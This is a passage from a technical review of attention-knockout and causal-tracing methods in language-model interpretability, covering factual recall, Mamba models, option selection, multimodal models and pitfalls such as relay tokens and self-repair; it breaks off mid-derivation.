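For extraction, they projected the output of each attention layer at the last position and counted an "extraction event" whenever the top token matched the model's final prediction. At least one attention layer produced an event for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, hence the claim that the mechanism accounts for about 70% of predictions. The figure is a share of correctly answered prompts, not of the information in each answer. Feed-forward blocks produced events for 31.3% and 41% of prompts. Even counting both types of sublayer, at least a fifth of GPT-2's correct answers show no extraction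 event.

The answer's average rank at the subject position was about 1,000th out of some 50,000 tokens, so the attention heads select it rather than just copy the top token. This selection also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers earlier, less enriched versions of the subject states, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

Another experiment combined extraction with knockout. In GPT-2, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when knockout blocked attention from the last position to the subject, to 31.5% when it blocked attention to the relation, and to 39.4% when it blocked only the last position's attention to itself. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from blocking any important connection, rather than from losing access to the subject or relation in particular.

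Some facts may be stored in the attention heads themselves. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". The test is approximate because it gives the head a raw token vector instead of the enriched state it normally receives.

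### How causal tracing differs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already studied factual prompts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject of the prompt so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. In the patched run, the researcher keeps this damage but restores one internal state from the clean run.

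Meng and colleagues damaged the subject by adding noise to its token vectors. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, swap in a different subject instead, to avoid the unnatural states that noise can cause. They measure the indirect effect of a state as the share of the lost probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

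If "Apple" has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

Causal tracing finds states that contain enough information to recover the answer, while knockout finds transfers that the answer depends on. Suppose "Music" holds the full name from layer 5 onwards, and attention copies it to "by" only in layer 30. Restoring the state at "Music" after any layer from 5 to 29 then brings the answer back, because the later layers recompute everything that follows from it. Causal tracing therefore marks 25 layers, while a knockout has an effect only if its window includes layer 30. Both results are correct, because causal tracing shows where the model holds the information and knockout shows when it moves.

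### Newer transformers

The late transfer from the subject has replicated well. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) reports it in three sizes of GPT-2, three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. Nearly all of the Llama and Mistral models also depended on the first position, most strongly in the final layers. The early transfer from the relation has weaker support. It was clear in GPT-2, but the paper does not list it among the features common to the newer transformers.

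Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, offer some support, from vocabulary projection, for the order Geva and colleagues describe. They gave Llama-3.2-3B factual prompts in six languages. If that order holds, then for a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", "religion" should become the top token at the last position before "Buddhism" does. At layer 16, the relation word ranked first in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The share of prompts where the correct English answer ranked first rose from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21. These results roughly match the predicted order, although the relation word ranked first in fewer than half of the prompts. It may still have been present in the others.

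The enrichment step may depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring the early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more.

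This result has two weaknesses. First, Choe and colleagues also restored a state while holding the attention output at its corrupted value, which should have removed the effect but made little difference in the Qwen-based models. They concluded that the test had failed to suppress attention and switched to zeroing the output of five layers at a time, which did point to attention. Second, early attention at the last subject token also gathers the rest of the subject's name. If information from "Beats" can't reach "Music", the model can't identify the company, wherever it stores the facts about it. The result therefore shows that Qwen models depend on early attention, but not that they store facts there.

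The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks at the last position are also less settled than the three-step account suggests. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, such as a request for a country's cities. It reports that attention contributes most to the last token in the middle layers, and feed-forward blocks contribute most in the late layers. It suggests that attention delivers information about the subject, which the feed-forward blocks may then use to promote the answers.

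These experiments mainly concern how a model arrives at an answer, and a strong transfer from the subject doesn't make the answer true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the vector was equally large for correct answers and one type of false answer, and smaller only for false answers that depended little on the subject. Geva and colleagues could not have seen this, because they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly.

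### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require the model to recall one fact to look up another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such prompts and tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models. They removed prompts that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation, because a correct answer to those might be a guess based on popularity or association.

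The researchers looked for Lennon at the token "Imagine" using Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into a second prompt and has the model describe the entity it represents. On correctly answered prompts, the description named the intermediate entity in 46% to 75% of cases, almost always from an early layer. The final answer appeared at the last position in 71% to 86% of these prompts, in later layers. This fits the three-step account, in which early layers at the subject do the first lookup and later layers at the last position do the second.

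To test the link between the two, Biran and colleagues blocked the last position from reading "Imagine", using a window of 7 layers. They also used vocabulary projection and Patchscopes, and counted a prompt if any of the three methods detected a transfer. This happened for 78% to 97% of correctly answered prompts, mostly in the middle layers. Because the count pools three methods, it doesn't show how often the knockout alone changed an answer.

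At the last position, feed-forward blocks promoted the predicted token more often than attention did on correct prompts in all six models. The shares were 68.5% and 28.8% in Llama 2 13B, and 48.1% and 21.9% in Llama 3 70B. Geva and colleagues had found roughly the reverse in GPT-2, with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks and 68.2% for attention. The tasks and models both differ, so we can't say which explains the change. Still, of the claims in the original account, the claim that attention does the extracting has generalized least well.

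The timing of these steps may explain why models often fail on two-fact questions when they can answer both halves separately. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer, such as Lennon, first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The transfer to the last position came at layer 10.2 when the model answered correctly and at layer 7.5 when it failed. On failed prompts, information seems to move to the last position before the model has found the intermediate answer. However, on failed prompts Biran and colleagues counted any change in the text as an effect, while on the others they required the loss of a correct answer. The looser criterion could by itself make transfers appear earlier. Llama 2 13B also shows the opposite pattern on both measures.

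A more direct test is "back-patching", which takes a state from a later layer and puts it into an earlier one, giving the model more layers to process it. This fixed 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and position. The test is lenient, since a prompt counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Still, these results suggest that the model often has the information it needs but runs out of layers to use it.

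### Answers supplied in the prompt

In many applications, software retrieves a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, so the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, GPT-4 wrote a passage that contained the answer exactly once.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the question reduced the answer's probability by less than 5% in both Llama 2 and Phi-2. Blocking attention from the last position to the answer in the passage reduced it by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. The late transfer from the subject therefore almost disappears when the passage contains the answer, although it is consistent when a model answers from memory.

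The knockouts support a weaker claim than Wadhwa and colleagues' conclusion that the models take a shortcut and hardly use their stored knowledge. At least 75% of the probability remained when the last position couldn't read the answer directly, so the model must have had another source. Other tokens in the passage may have relayed the answer, or the model may have recalled it from stored knowledge. The passage would normally name the subject too, which gives the model a second place to read the subject from.

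Their causal tracing is inconclusive. The effect of restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in Llama 2 fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one. However, when there was a passage, they corrupted all of it as well as the subject, so a single restored state had to offset much more corruption. They also used only 50 prompts.

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, supports the earlier evidence on where the model reads. The paper tested facts that a user states in the prompt, such as a dog's name. The model took the value from the position where the user had stated it, and the subject's position held no copy. So a stated fact doesn't seem to go through subject enrichment. A knockout study limited to the subject's position would miss the transfer of the value.

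### Models without attention

Mamba is a family of language models that use state-space layers in place of attention. Such a layer keeps a running state, which it shrinks and updates at each token. There is no attention edge to block, so a researcher first has to construct an equivalent. The influence of source position $j$ on reading position $i$ in one channel of the layer is

$$M_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{t=j+1}^{i} A_t \right) B_j,$$

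where $B_j$ controls what the token writes into the state, each $A_t$ is the factor by which the state shrinks at one step, and $C_i$ controls what the reading position takes out. If every factor is 0.9, a token four steps back keeps about 66% of its influence. Setting $M_{ij}$ to zero looks like the natural counterpart of an attention knockout.

Sharma and colleagues tried this in Mamba-2.8b and found that the model could often still use information from the blocked token. Before the state-space operation, each layer mixes every token with the three before it. In the Beats prompt, this mixing therefore carries traces of "Music" to "is", "owned" and "by". A nonlinear function follows, which makes those traces hard to subtract exactly.

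A blunter intervention replaces what a token feeds into the layer with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which cuts the token off from all later positions at once. In tests on 700 facts, using windows of 10 layers, blocking the relation tokens in the early to middle layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had one effect in the early layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of the name, and another in layers 43 to 48.

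Causal tracing, a quite different intervention, places the handover from the last subject token to the last position at about the same layers as the later of these effects in the same model. Restoring the state at the last subject token helped up to about layer 46 and hardly at all after that, while restoring the state at the last position brought back the whole answer only after layer 46. But because the block affects every later token, Sharma and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about the last position in particular.

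Endy and colleagues returned to removing single connections, this time comparing Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 with GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models answered correctly. Blocking the subject mattered in the later-middle layers of every model. Blocking the relation mattered in the very early layers of GPT-2, but only in the later layers of the Mamba models.

This seems to conflict with the early relation effect in Sharma and colleagues' study, but the two interventions block different paths between tokens. Relation tokens may pass information to one another early and to the last position only later, which would make both results right. The mixing step could also hide an early transfer in Endy and colleagues' experiment, since relation tokens often come directly before the last position and the step would carry their information there anyway.

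Endy and colleagues also found that channels which forget slowly account for nearly all of the effect of blocking the subject. This is expected, because a channel with a shrinking factor of 0.5 keeps only 6% of a token's influence after four steps. A stranger result is that removing the last position's connection to itself over the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They leave this unexplained. It shows that the connection can lower the probability of the correct answer, so a knockout experiment that measures only drops would miss part of what these layers do.

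## Where task information moves

A model recalls facts from its weights, but in many other tasks the prompt supplies the information the model needs, such as solved examples, a list of options, or an image with a question about it. Researchers have used knockout to find which tokens collect this information and in which layers the model passes it on.

### Label words in solved examples

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The prompt might contain two film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a third review without a label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used an early form of knockout to study how the examples influence the predicted label. They blocked attention from the label words to the text before them in GPT-2, either in the first five layers or in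 the last five. The predictions changed considerably when they blocked the first five layers, but changed little when they blocked the last five or isolated randomly chosen words instead of the labels.

Wang and colleagues concluded that information about each example moves to its label word in the shallow layers, then from the label words to the last position in the deep layers, which would make the label words relay tokens. The knockout supports only the first step. For the second, they relied on gradients and on how well the attention to each label word predicted the model's choice. This evidence doesn't show that the choice depends on the attention edges between the label words and the last position.

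### Option names in Laya

*Deneb-Vritra*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Intel, uses knockout on a task where two parts of the prompt can contradict each other. Laya, the model it studies, has 421 million parameters and chooses between options in a single pass, without generating text. A marker token precedes each option, which has a short name and a one-sentence description. After 28 layers, a small output network turns the state at each marker into a score, and the model picks the option with the highest score. Laya is an encoder, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and a marker can therefore attend to the option that follows it.

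Laya often chooses an option by its name, even though the description is supposed to define the option. To show this, the researchers moved each name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer complains about an invoice and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the swap, "billing" precedes the description of technical problems, and "other" precedes the description that fits the complaint. On 951 questions with names moved this way, the released version of Laya picked the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the one with the right description 29.8%.

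Most of the experiments use a version of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic examples. On a sample of 320 swapped questions, the fine-tuned version followed the name 66.9% of the time. Blocking every marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. The block hardly changed accuracy when the names were in their proper places, from 90.3% to 90.0%. It had a smaller effect on the released version, where name-following fell from 54.1% to 28.1%.

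The researchers chose layers and heads using two sets of options, departments and topics, and held out two others, hardware failures and sentiments, for testing. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model followed the name on swapped questions, for different blocks in layers 14 to 17.

| What the markers could not read | Name followed, selection sets | Name followed, test sets | Accuracy with original names |
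|---|---|---|---|
| (no block) | 58.8% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| their own name | 13.1% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| their own description | 81.9% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| the customer's text | 58.8% | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| the other options | 61.9% | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| the question | 58.1% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

The last three rows are controls. Those blocks hardly changed name-following, although the markers attend heavily to the blocked tokens. In the middle layers, an average of 27.4% of the markers' attention went to the question, compared with about 12% to their own names even in the six layers where the names got the most. Blocking the descriptions had the opposite effect from blocking the names, which suggests that information from both reaches the markers in these layers and the stronger signal determines which one the model follows.

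The drop from 75.0% to 19.4% on the test sets shows that the choice of layers carries over to other options. Because the fine-tuning covered all four sets, the drop doesn't establish whether the result holds for options the model has never seen. A second version, fine-tuned without the test sets, gives better evidence on this. The same block cut its name-following from 64.4% to 17.5% on questions from all four sets.

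The names matter even though accuracy on ordinary questions stays steady. When the name and the description agree, the model can answer from either. After the researchers deleted the descriptions, accuracy was 83.8% with no block, 61.5% with the names blocked in layers 14 to 17, and 12.7% with the names blocked in every layer. So the four-layer block lets through enough information about the names to answer most questions, but not enough to outweigh a description that contradicts them.

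A third version shows that a knockout can have a small effect even when the model uses the blocked information. Its training data included options with random names and options with another option's name, and it followed the name on only 11.2% of the sample. Blocking the names lowered this to 4.7%, while blocking the descriptions instead raised it to 55.9%. The model evidently still used the names, but the descriptions usually outweighed them.

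In the control that blocked the customer's text, accuracy stayed at 90.3% even when the markers couldn't attend to the text in any of the 28 layers. This is puzzling because the right department depends on what the customer wrote. The names and descriptions probably attend to the text first and pass the relevant information to the markers. Blocking attention between the text and the option tokens would test this directly, but the reported results don't include that test. The output network also mixes tokens and could bring in the text at the end, although skipping it lowered accuracy by less than one point in a separate test.

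### Locating the transfer in Laya

Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 had nearly the same effect as blocking them in layers 16 to 19, while blocking them in layers 12 to 15 or 18 to 21 had much less. *Deneb-Vritra* therefore places the transfer in layers 14 to 19, but the two effective windows share only layers 16 and 17. Blocking single layers supports this narrower range. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered name-following by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the drop from blocking layers 14 to 17.

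Activation patching points to the same layer. The researchers copied parts of the residual stream from a run with the original names into the run with swapped names and measured how much of the lost margin came back. (The margin is the right option's score minus that of its best competitor.)

| States copied (selection sets) | After layer 12 | After layer 15 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
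| Markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% |
| Names | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% |

Correcting the names helps until their information has moved to the markers, after which correcting the markers helps instead. On the test sets, the share restored by correcting the markers rose from 14% after layer 15 to 70% after layer 16. Copying the description states restored nothing, although the knockout shows that the markers use them. Patching can't reveal the descriptions' role because their wording is the same in both runs.

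Many heads share the transfer. The researchers replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average, one head at a time. The largest drop in name-following was 8.8 points, which is within the noise for a sample of 80 questions. Replacing the ten heads with the largest effects lowered name-following on the test sets only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Replacing 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions then fell to 41.9%. Blocking edges is more selective because it removes only one of each head's inputs, while replacing a head's output removes the head's entire effect.

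Attention weights indicated fairly well which layers affected name-following, but not which heads did. Across 13 windows, the share of attention that markers gave to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the drop in name-following. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.) Across the 448 heads, the correlation was 0.01. The head that attended most to the names, with 74.8% of its weight on them, was not among the 20 with the largest effects. Two heads tied for the largest drop in name-following, and one of them gave the names no measurable attention.

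The two correlations are not quite comparable because the researchers blocked only the edges to the names when testing layers, but removed the whole output when testing heads. A head can matter for reasons unrelated to reading names, such as preparing the text for other tokens, so blocking the name edges in one head at a time would have been a fairer test. The layer correlation is also less certain than it looks because neighbouring windows share two layers.

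Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 12 scorable predictions, and 9 failed. They expected the markers to attend to the names in the first third of the network, but blocking that attention there lowered name-following by at most 0.6 points. They expected ten heads to account for at least half of the summed effect of all heads, but those heads accounted for 29%. They also expected accuracy to fall most when the markers couldn't attend to the text. No outside party time-stamped the predictions, but the failures still show that guessing a pathway from the prompt's layout is unreliable.

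The study covers one architecture and four sets of options with short, mostly familiar names. A language model wrote all the questions, and the inputs averaged 101 tokens. Most of Laya's layers can attend to only 64 tokens in either direction, so information may have to take other routes in longer texts.

### Reading images and video through the question

In a model that answers questions about images, each image becomes many tokens in the same sequence as the question. The last position could attend to the image tokens directly, or the question tokens could attend to them first and pass relevant information to the last position. Knockout can distinguish these routes by blocking attention to the image tokens from either the last position or the question tokens.

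*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find out how irrelevant images lead a model to wrong answers. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, multiple-choice questions about one image and included five irrelevant images alongside it. The irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, so finding the right image was not the main problem.

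For the knockouts, they counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right wherever the correct option appeared in the list. The model answered 2,323 questions correctly only without the irrelevant images, and another 4,118 correctly with or without them. They tested both groups to measure how many wrong answers a knockout corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. The table shows the results for layers 9 to 17.

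| Reading positions | What they could not read | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| last position only | irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |
| all tokens after the images | irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| all tokens outside the irrelevant images | irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| every image | anything before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking the last position alone repaired almost nothing, so most of the harm must pass through other tokens first. Also blocking the question, the options and the instructions on how to answer repaired about 1,090 answers and broke about 200, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the question tokens. This wider block had the most effect in the middle layers, and repaired only 19% in layers 0 to 8 and 7% in layers 18 to 27.

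The fourth block adapts a mask that other researchers proposed for keeping images apart. It repaired about 230 answers and broke about 2,350. Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that the route through the text tokens is more important than transfer between images. But this block also stops the relevant image from reading the start of the prompt, including the attention sink at the first token, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the other images. The second and third rows allow a fairer comparison. The third block also stops the relevant image and the separators between images from reading the irrelevant images, and it repaired only 9 points more than the second.

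When only a band of layers is blocked, the last position may still read the images in other layers. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by blocking every layer at once. They used pairs of Italian sentences about a video that differ in one detail, and tested whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. On 1,600 pairs about the causes of events, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 81% of the time with the video and 62% of the time without it.

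Blocking attention from all the text in the user's prompt to the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, while blocking attention from the response to the video raised it by 0.25 points. Testa and colleagues also report that these blocks changed 21.62% and 4.38% of choices, respectively. These figures imply that the first block made 297 correct choices wrong and 49 wrong choices correct, while the second made 33 correct choices wrong and 37 wrong choices correct. The direct route from the video to the response therefore affects some individual answers, but it helps about as often as it hurts.

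Most of the useful video information went to the two candidate sentences in the prompt. Blocking the first sentence from reading the video lowered performance by 7.9 points and blocking the second lowered it by 4.9, while blocking the instruction lowered it by 0.8. The pattern was weaker for pairs about the order of events, but even with the video, the model chose correctly on 43% of those pairs, which is below chance.

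Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, traced the route from its beginning, where the frames of a video exchange information. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter image model, on videos and kept only the questions it answered correctly. In the first 16 layers, they then blocked attention from each frame to earlier frames.

| Task | Options | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
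| Scene change | 2 | 18.0% |
| Order of actions | 2 | 20.2% |
| Action or its opposite | 2 | 24.1% |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8% |

The number of options partly explains the difference between tasks. A model reduced to guessing would lose half of its correct answers with two options and three quarters with four. Even so, the losses in the last two tasks are closer to those expected from guessing. The dependence on earlier frames seems to come from training on video, because similar attention knockouts mostly had little effect on the original image model.

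Using attention knockout over windows of 9 layers, Kim and colleagues found that information moves from the video to the question and option tokens in the early to middle layers, and from the correct option to the last position in the middle to late layers. The route to the correct option depended on the task. For actions and scene changes, information moved mainly from the video directly to the option tokens. For moving objects, information about the object moved first to the rest of the question and then to the option tokens.

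To check this account, Kim and colleagues kept only the transfers that had mattered in the knockouts and blocked all others, including every edge from the video to the last position. This left 42% of the attention edges. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 51.2% on TVBench, the benchmark they had used to find the routes, and from 30.2% to 29.2% on a second benchmark, TOMATO. Blocking the same number of edges at random lowered accuracy to 40.1% and 23.1%, respectively. TOMATO is the better test because it wasn't used to find the routes. The indirect route is enough to maintain overall accuracy, though the model may not give the same answers, since newly wrong and newly correct answers can cancel out.

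### When a model reads the input directly

Models do not always rely on the indirect route. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang and colleagues compared two tasks in four audio models: transcribing speech and answering multiple-choice questions about recordings. For transcription, blocking the answer tokens from reading the audio generally hurt performance most. For the questions, blocking either step of the indirect route, from audio to prompt or from prompt to answer, generally lowered accuracy more. Blocking the audio-to-prompt step tended to matter in earlier layers than blocking the prompt-to-answer step, as the indirect route requires.

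The difference makes sense because a transcript has to reproduce every word in order, while a multiple-choice answer needs only a summary that a few prompt tokens could hold. But the separation is a matter of degree, since one of the models, Step-Audio-R1, also depended strongly on reading the prompt when it transcribed speech.

The two routes may explain a weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the same models. When they joined two recordings, word error rates in transcription rose by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Questions about the content and order of the two recordings were much harder. Three of the models had recognised at least 85% of the sounds in single clips but answered only 35% to 67% of these questions correctly.

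Information about the sounds had nevertheless reached the prompt tokens. Simple classifiers trained on the states of those tokens identified the sounds with 67% to 90% accuracy in the best layer for each combination of the three models and the sound types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail to retrieve or use this information when they generate the answer. Their knockout experiments can't confirm this, because they used ordinary recordings that the models mostly handled well, and errors may not arise in the route that supports correct answers.

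## When a knockout misleads

Four problems can distort the result of a knockout. Relay tokens, compensation elsewhere in the model and routes outside attention make the effect look too small, because the model still produces the answer even though it normally uses the blocked edges. General damage makes the effect look too large, because the block disrupts more than the information it was meant to remove. Several of these problems can affect the same knockout.

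### Relay tokens

Relay tokens weaken any knockout that stops only the last position from attending to the source, because every other position can still do so and pass the source's content on.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, which studies whether a question should come before or after an image in a prompt. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B 250 yes/no questions in both orders. In all 36 text layers, they blocked the answer position from reading the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

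| What the answer position could not read | Question before image (57.6% with no block) | Question after image (58.8% with no block) |
|---|---|---|
| question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the question came last, the block lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. Abhinandan and colleagues explain in an appendix that the tokens after the question, such as the instruction to answer yes or no, could still attend to it and pass its information on. The 5.6-point drop therefore measures what direct attention to the question adds to the information relayed by those tokens. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing scores 50%, so the block removed 5.6 of only 8.8 points above chance.

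Relay tokens may also explain part of the result with the question first, where blocking the question made no difference and Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the image instead. In that order, the image tokens can attend to the question. When the researchers asked two different questions about one picture, the final-layer states of its image tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.825. (With the image first, the similarity was exactly 1, because the image tokens couldn't attend to either question.) Some of the 9.6 points lost by blocking the image could therefore come from losing information about the question that the image tokens carried.

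Relay tokens are likely when blocking attention from the last position alone has little effect but blocking it from all later positions has a large effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in models that debate one another. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses, and answer again. Blocking the final token, in every attention layer, from attending to the messages of peers who disagreed removed only about 20% to 30% of the messages' effect on the answer. Blocking every position after the messages from attending to them removed at least 80%. Huynh and colleagues' result for irrelevant images, described earlier, follows the same pattern.

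To find the relay tokens, a researcher can block one group of candidates at a time from reading the source. Batra and colleagues blocked the tokens of the answer prefix, which come just before the final token, and this removed at most 9% of the effect. The relay tokens are probably further back, perhaps in the model's own earlier response, which follows the peer messages in the prompt. Alternatively, several groups may each be able to relay the information, so blocking any one of them would have little effect.

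Blocking the relay tokens too tests a different claim rather than making the first measurement more accurate. Blocking only "by" from reading "Beats Music" tests whether the prediction depends on the last position reading the name directly, while blocking "is", "owned" and "by" tests whether it depends on any later token reading the name. If the second block covers every layer of a standard transformer, the answer is almost certainly yes, because the name has no other way to reach the output. The experiment then mostly confirms that the model can't name the owner without information about which company the prompt mentions.

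The wider block also shifts the relay tokens' attention from the source to other tokens, which may change the other information they carry. Blocking the last position from attending to the relay tokens is even less selective, since it cuts off everything they carry, including any instructions.

Abhinandan and colleagues say that their wider knockout behaved less cleanly, and they use it only as supporting evidence. When the question came first, extending the image block to all positions after the question increased the accuracy loss to 20.4 points, leaving an implied accuracy of 37.2%. A model without access to the image should score about 50% on balanced questions. The much lower score suggests that the block also had some other effect, unless one answer was much more common than the other.

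### Attention self-repair

The softmax can hide a token's importance within a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example in which a head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0.

| Blocked before the softmax | New weights | Head's output |
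|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| first token | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| second token | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

When either of two tokens is enough to produce the output, someone who blocks one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they supply the whole output. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two. If only one soldier had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so testing the soldiers one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

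Gradients have the same blind spot, which matters because researchers often use them as a cheap estimate of what many separate interventions would do. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, $a_j$ its score before the softmax, $z$ the model's final score for the answer, and $g_j$ the rate at which $z$ changes with $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

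Raising one token's score takes weight from the others. If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, each difference $g_j - g_k$ between them is zero, and any tokens that contribute differently have almost no weight. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even when $g_j$ is large.

The result holds without exact zeros. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values, the clean output is 0.99. Blocking either of the first two tokens lowers it by about 0.01, while blocking both lowers it by 0.99. If the final score equals the head's output, its gradient with respect to each of the first two attention scores is about 0.005.

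To test whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues took the 1% of attention weights that contributed most to the output. They kept cases in which at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and made nearly equal contributions per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, blocking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately.

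This is good evidence that attention self-repair is common, but it doesn't show how often self-repair would mislead a knockout study. The count depends on thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose only to get a set of cases they could plot, and it doesn't measure what share of important edges is affected. They also compared joint and separate blocks only in cases that already met the criterion.

Researchers can check whether tokens substitute for one another by blocking groups with similar content and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. A much larger joint effect means that they do. In the Beats prompt, the check requires blocking "Beats" and "Music" together as well as separately. Testing every pair of sources for one reading position takes 105 runs with 15 sources and 4,950 with 100, so on long prompts researchers have to choose the groups by meaning or attention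 weight.

A second check is to zero the attention weight after the softmax rather than block the score before it. In the first example, zeroing either token's weight halves the output. If zeroing a weight has a clear effect but blocking its score has none, redistribution within the head is a likely reason. For gradients, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass so that more tokens count. This step is part of a method that scored well on a circuit-finding benchmark.

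Edin and colleagues point out that whether to report the joint effect depends on whether the change under study would affect both tokens. If the question is whether the model needs the company's name, the knockout should cover both. But if it is what would happen if "Beats" alone were unreadable, the correct answer may be that nothing would change.

### Repair by later components

Even when a block changes what a head or layer produces, later parts of the model can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then measured how much the score of the model's top answer changed. They compared that change with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the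 score apart from any influence on later layers.

Removing a layer usually lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should be at least that large, and larger if later layers rely on the layer's output. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, and several late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the drop. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so training for robustness to missing parts doesn't explain the repair.

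Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar repair when they replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the answer's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

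Part of this repair needs no backup component. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For a head whose output affects no later component except this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct},$$

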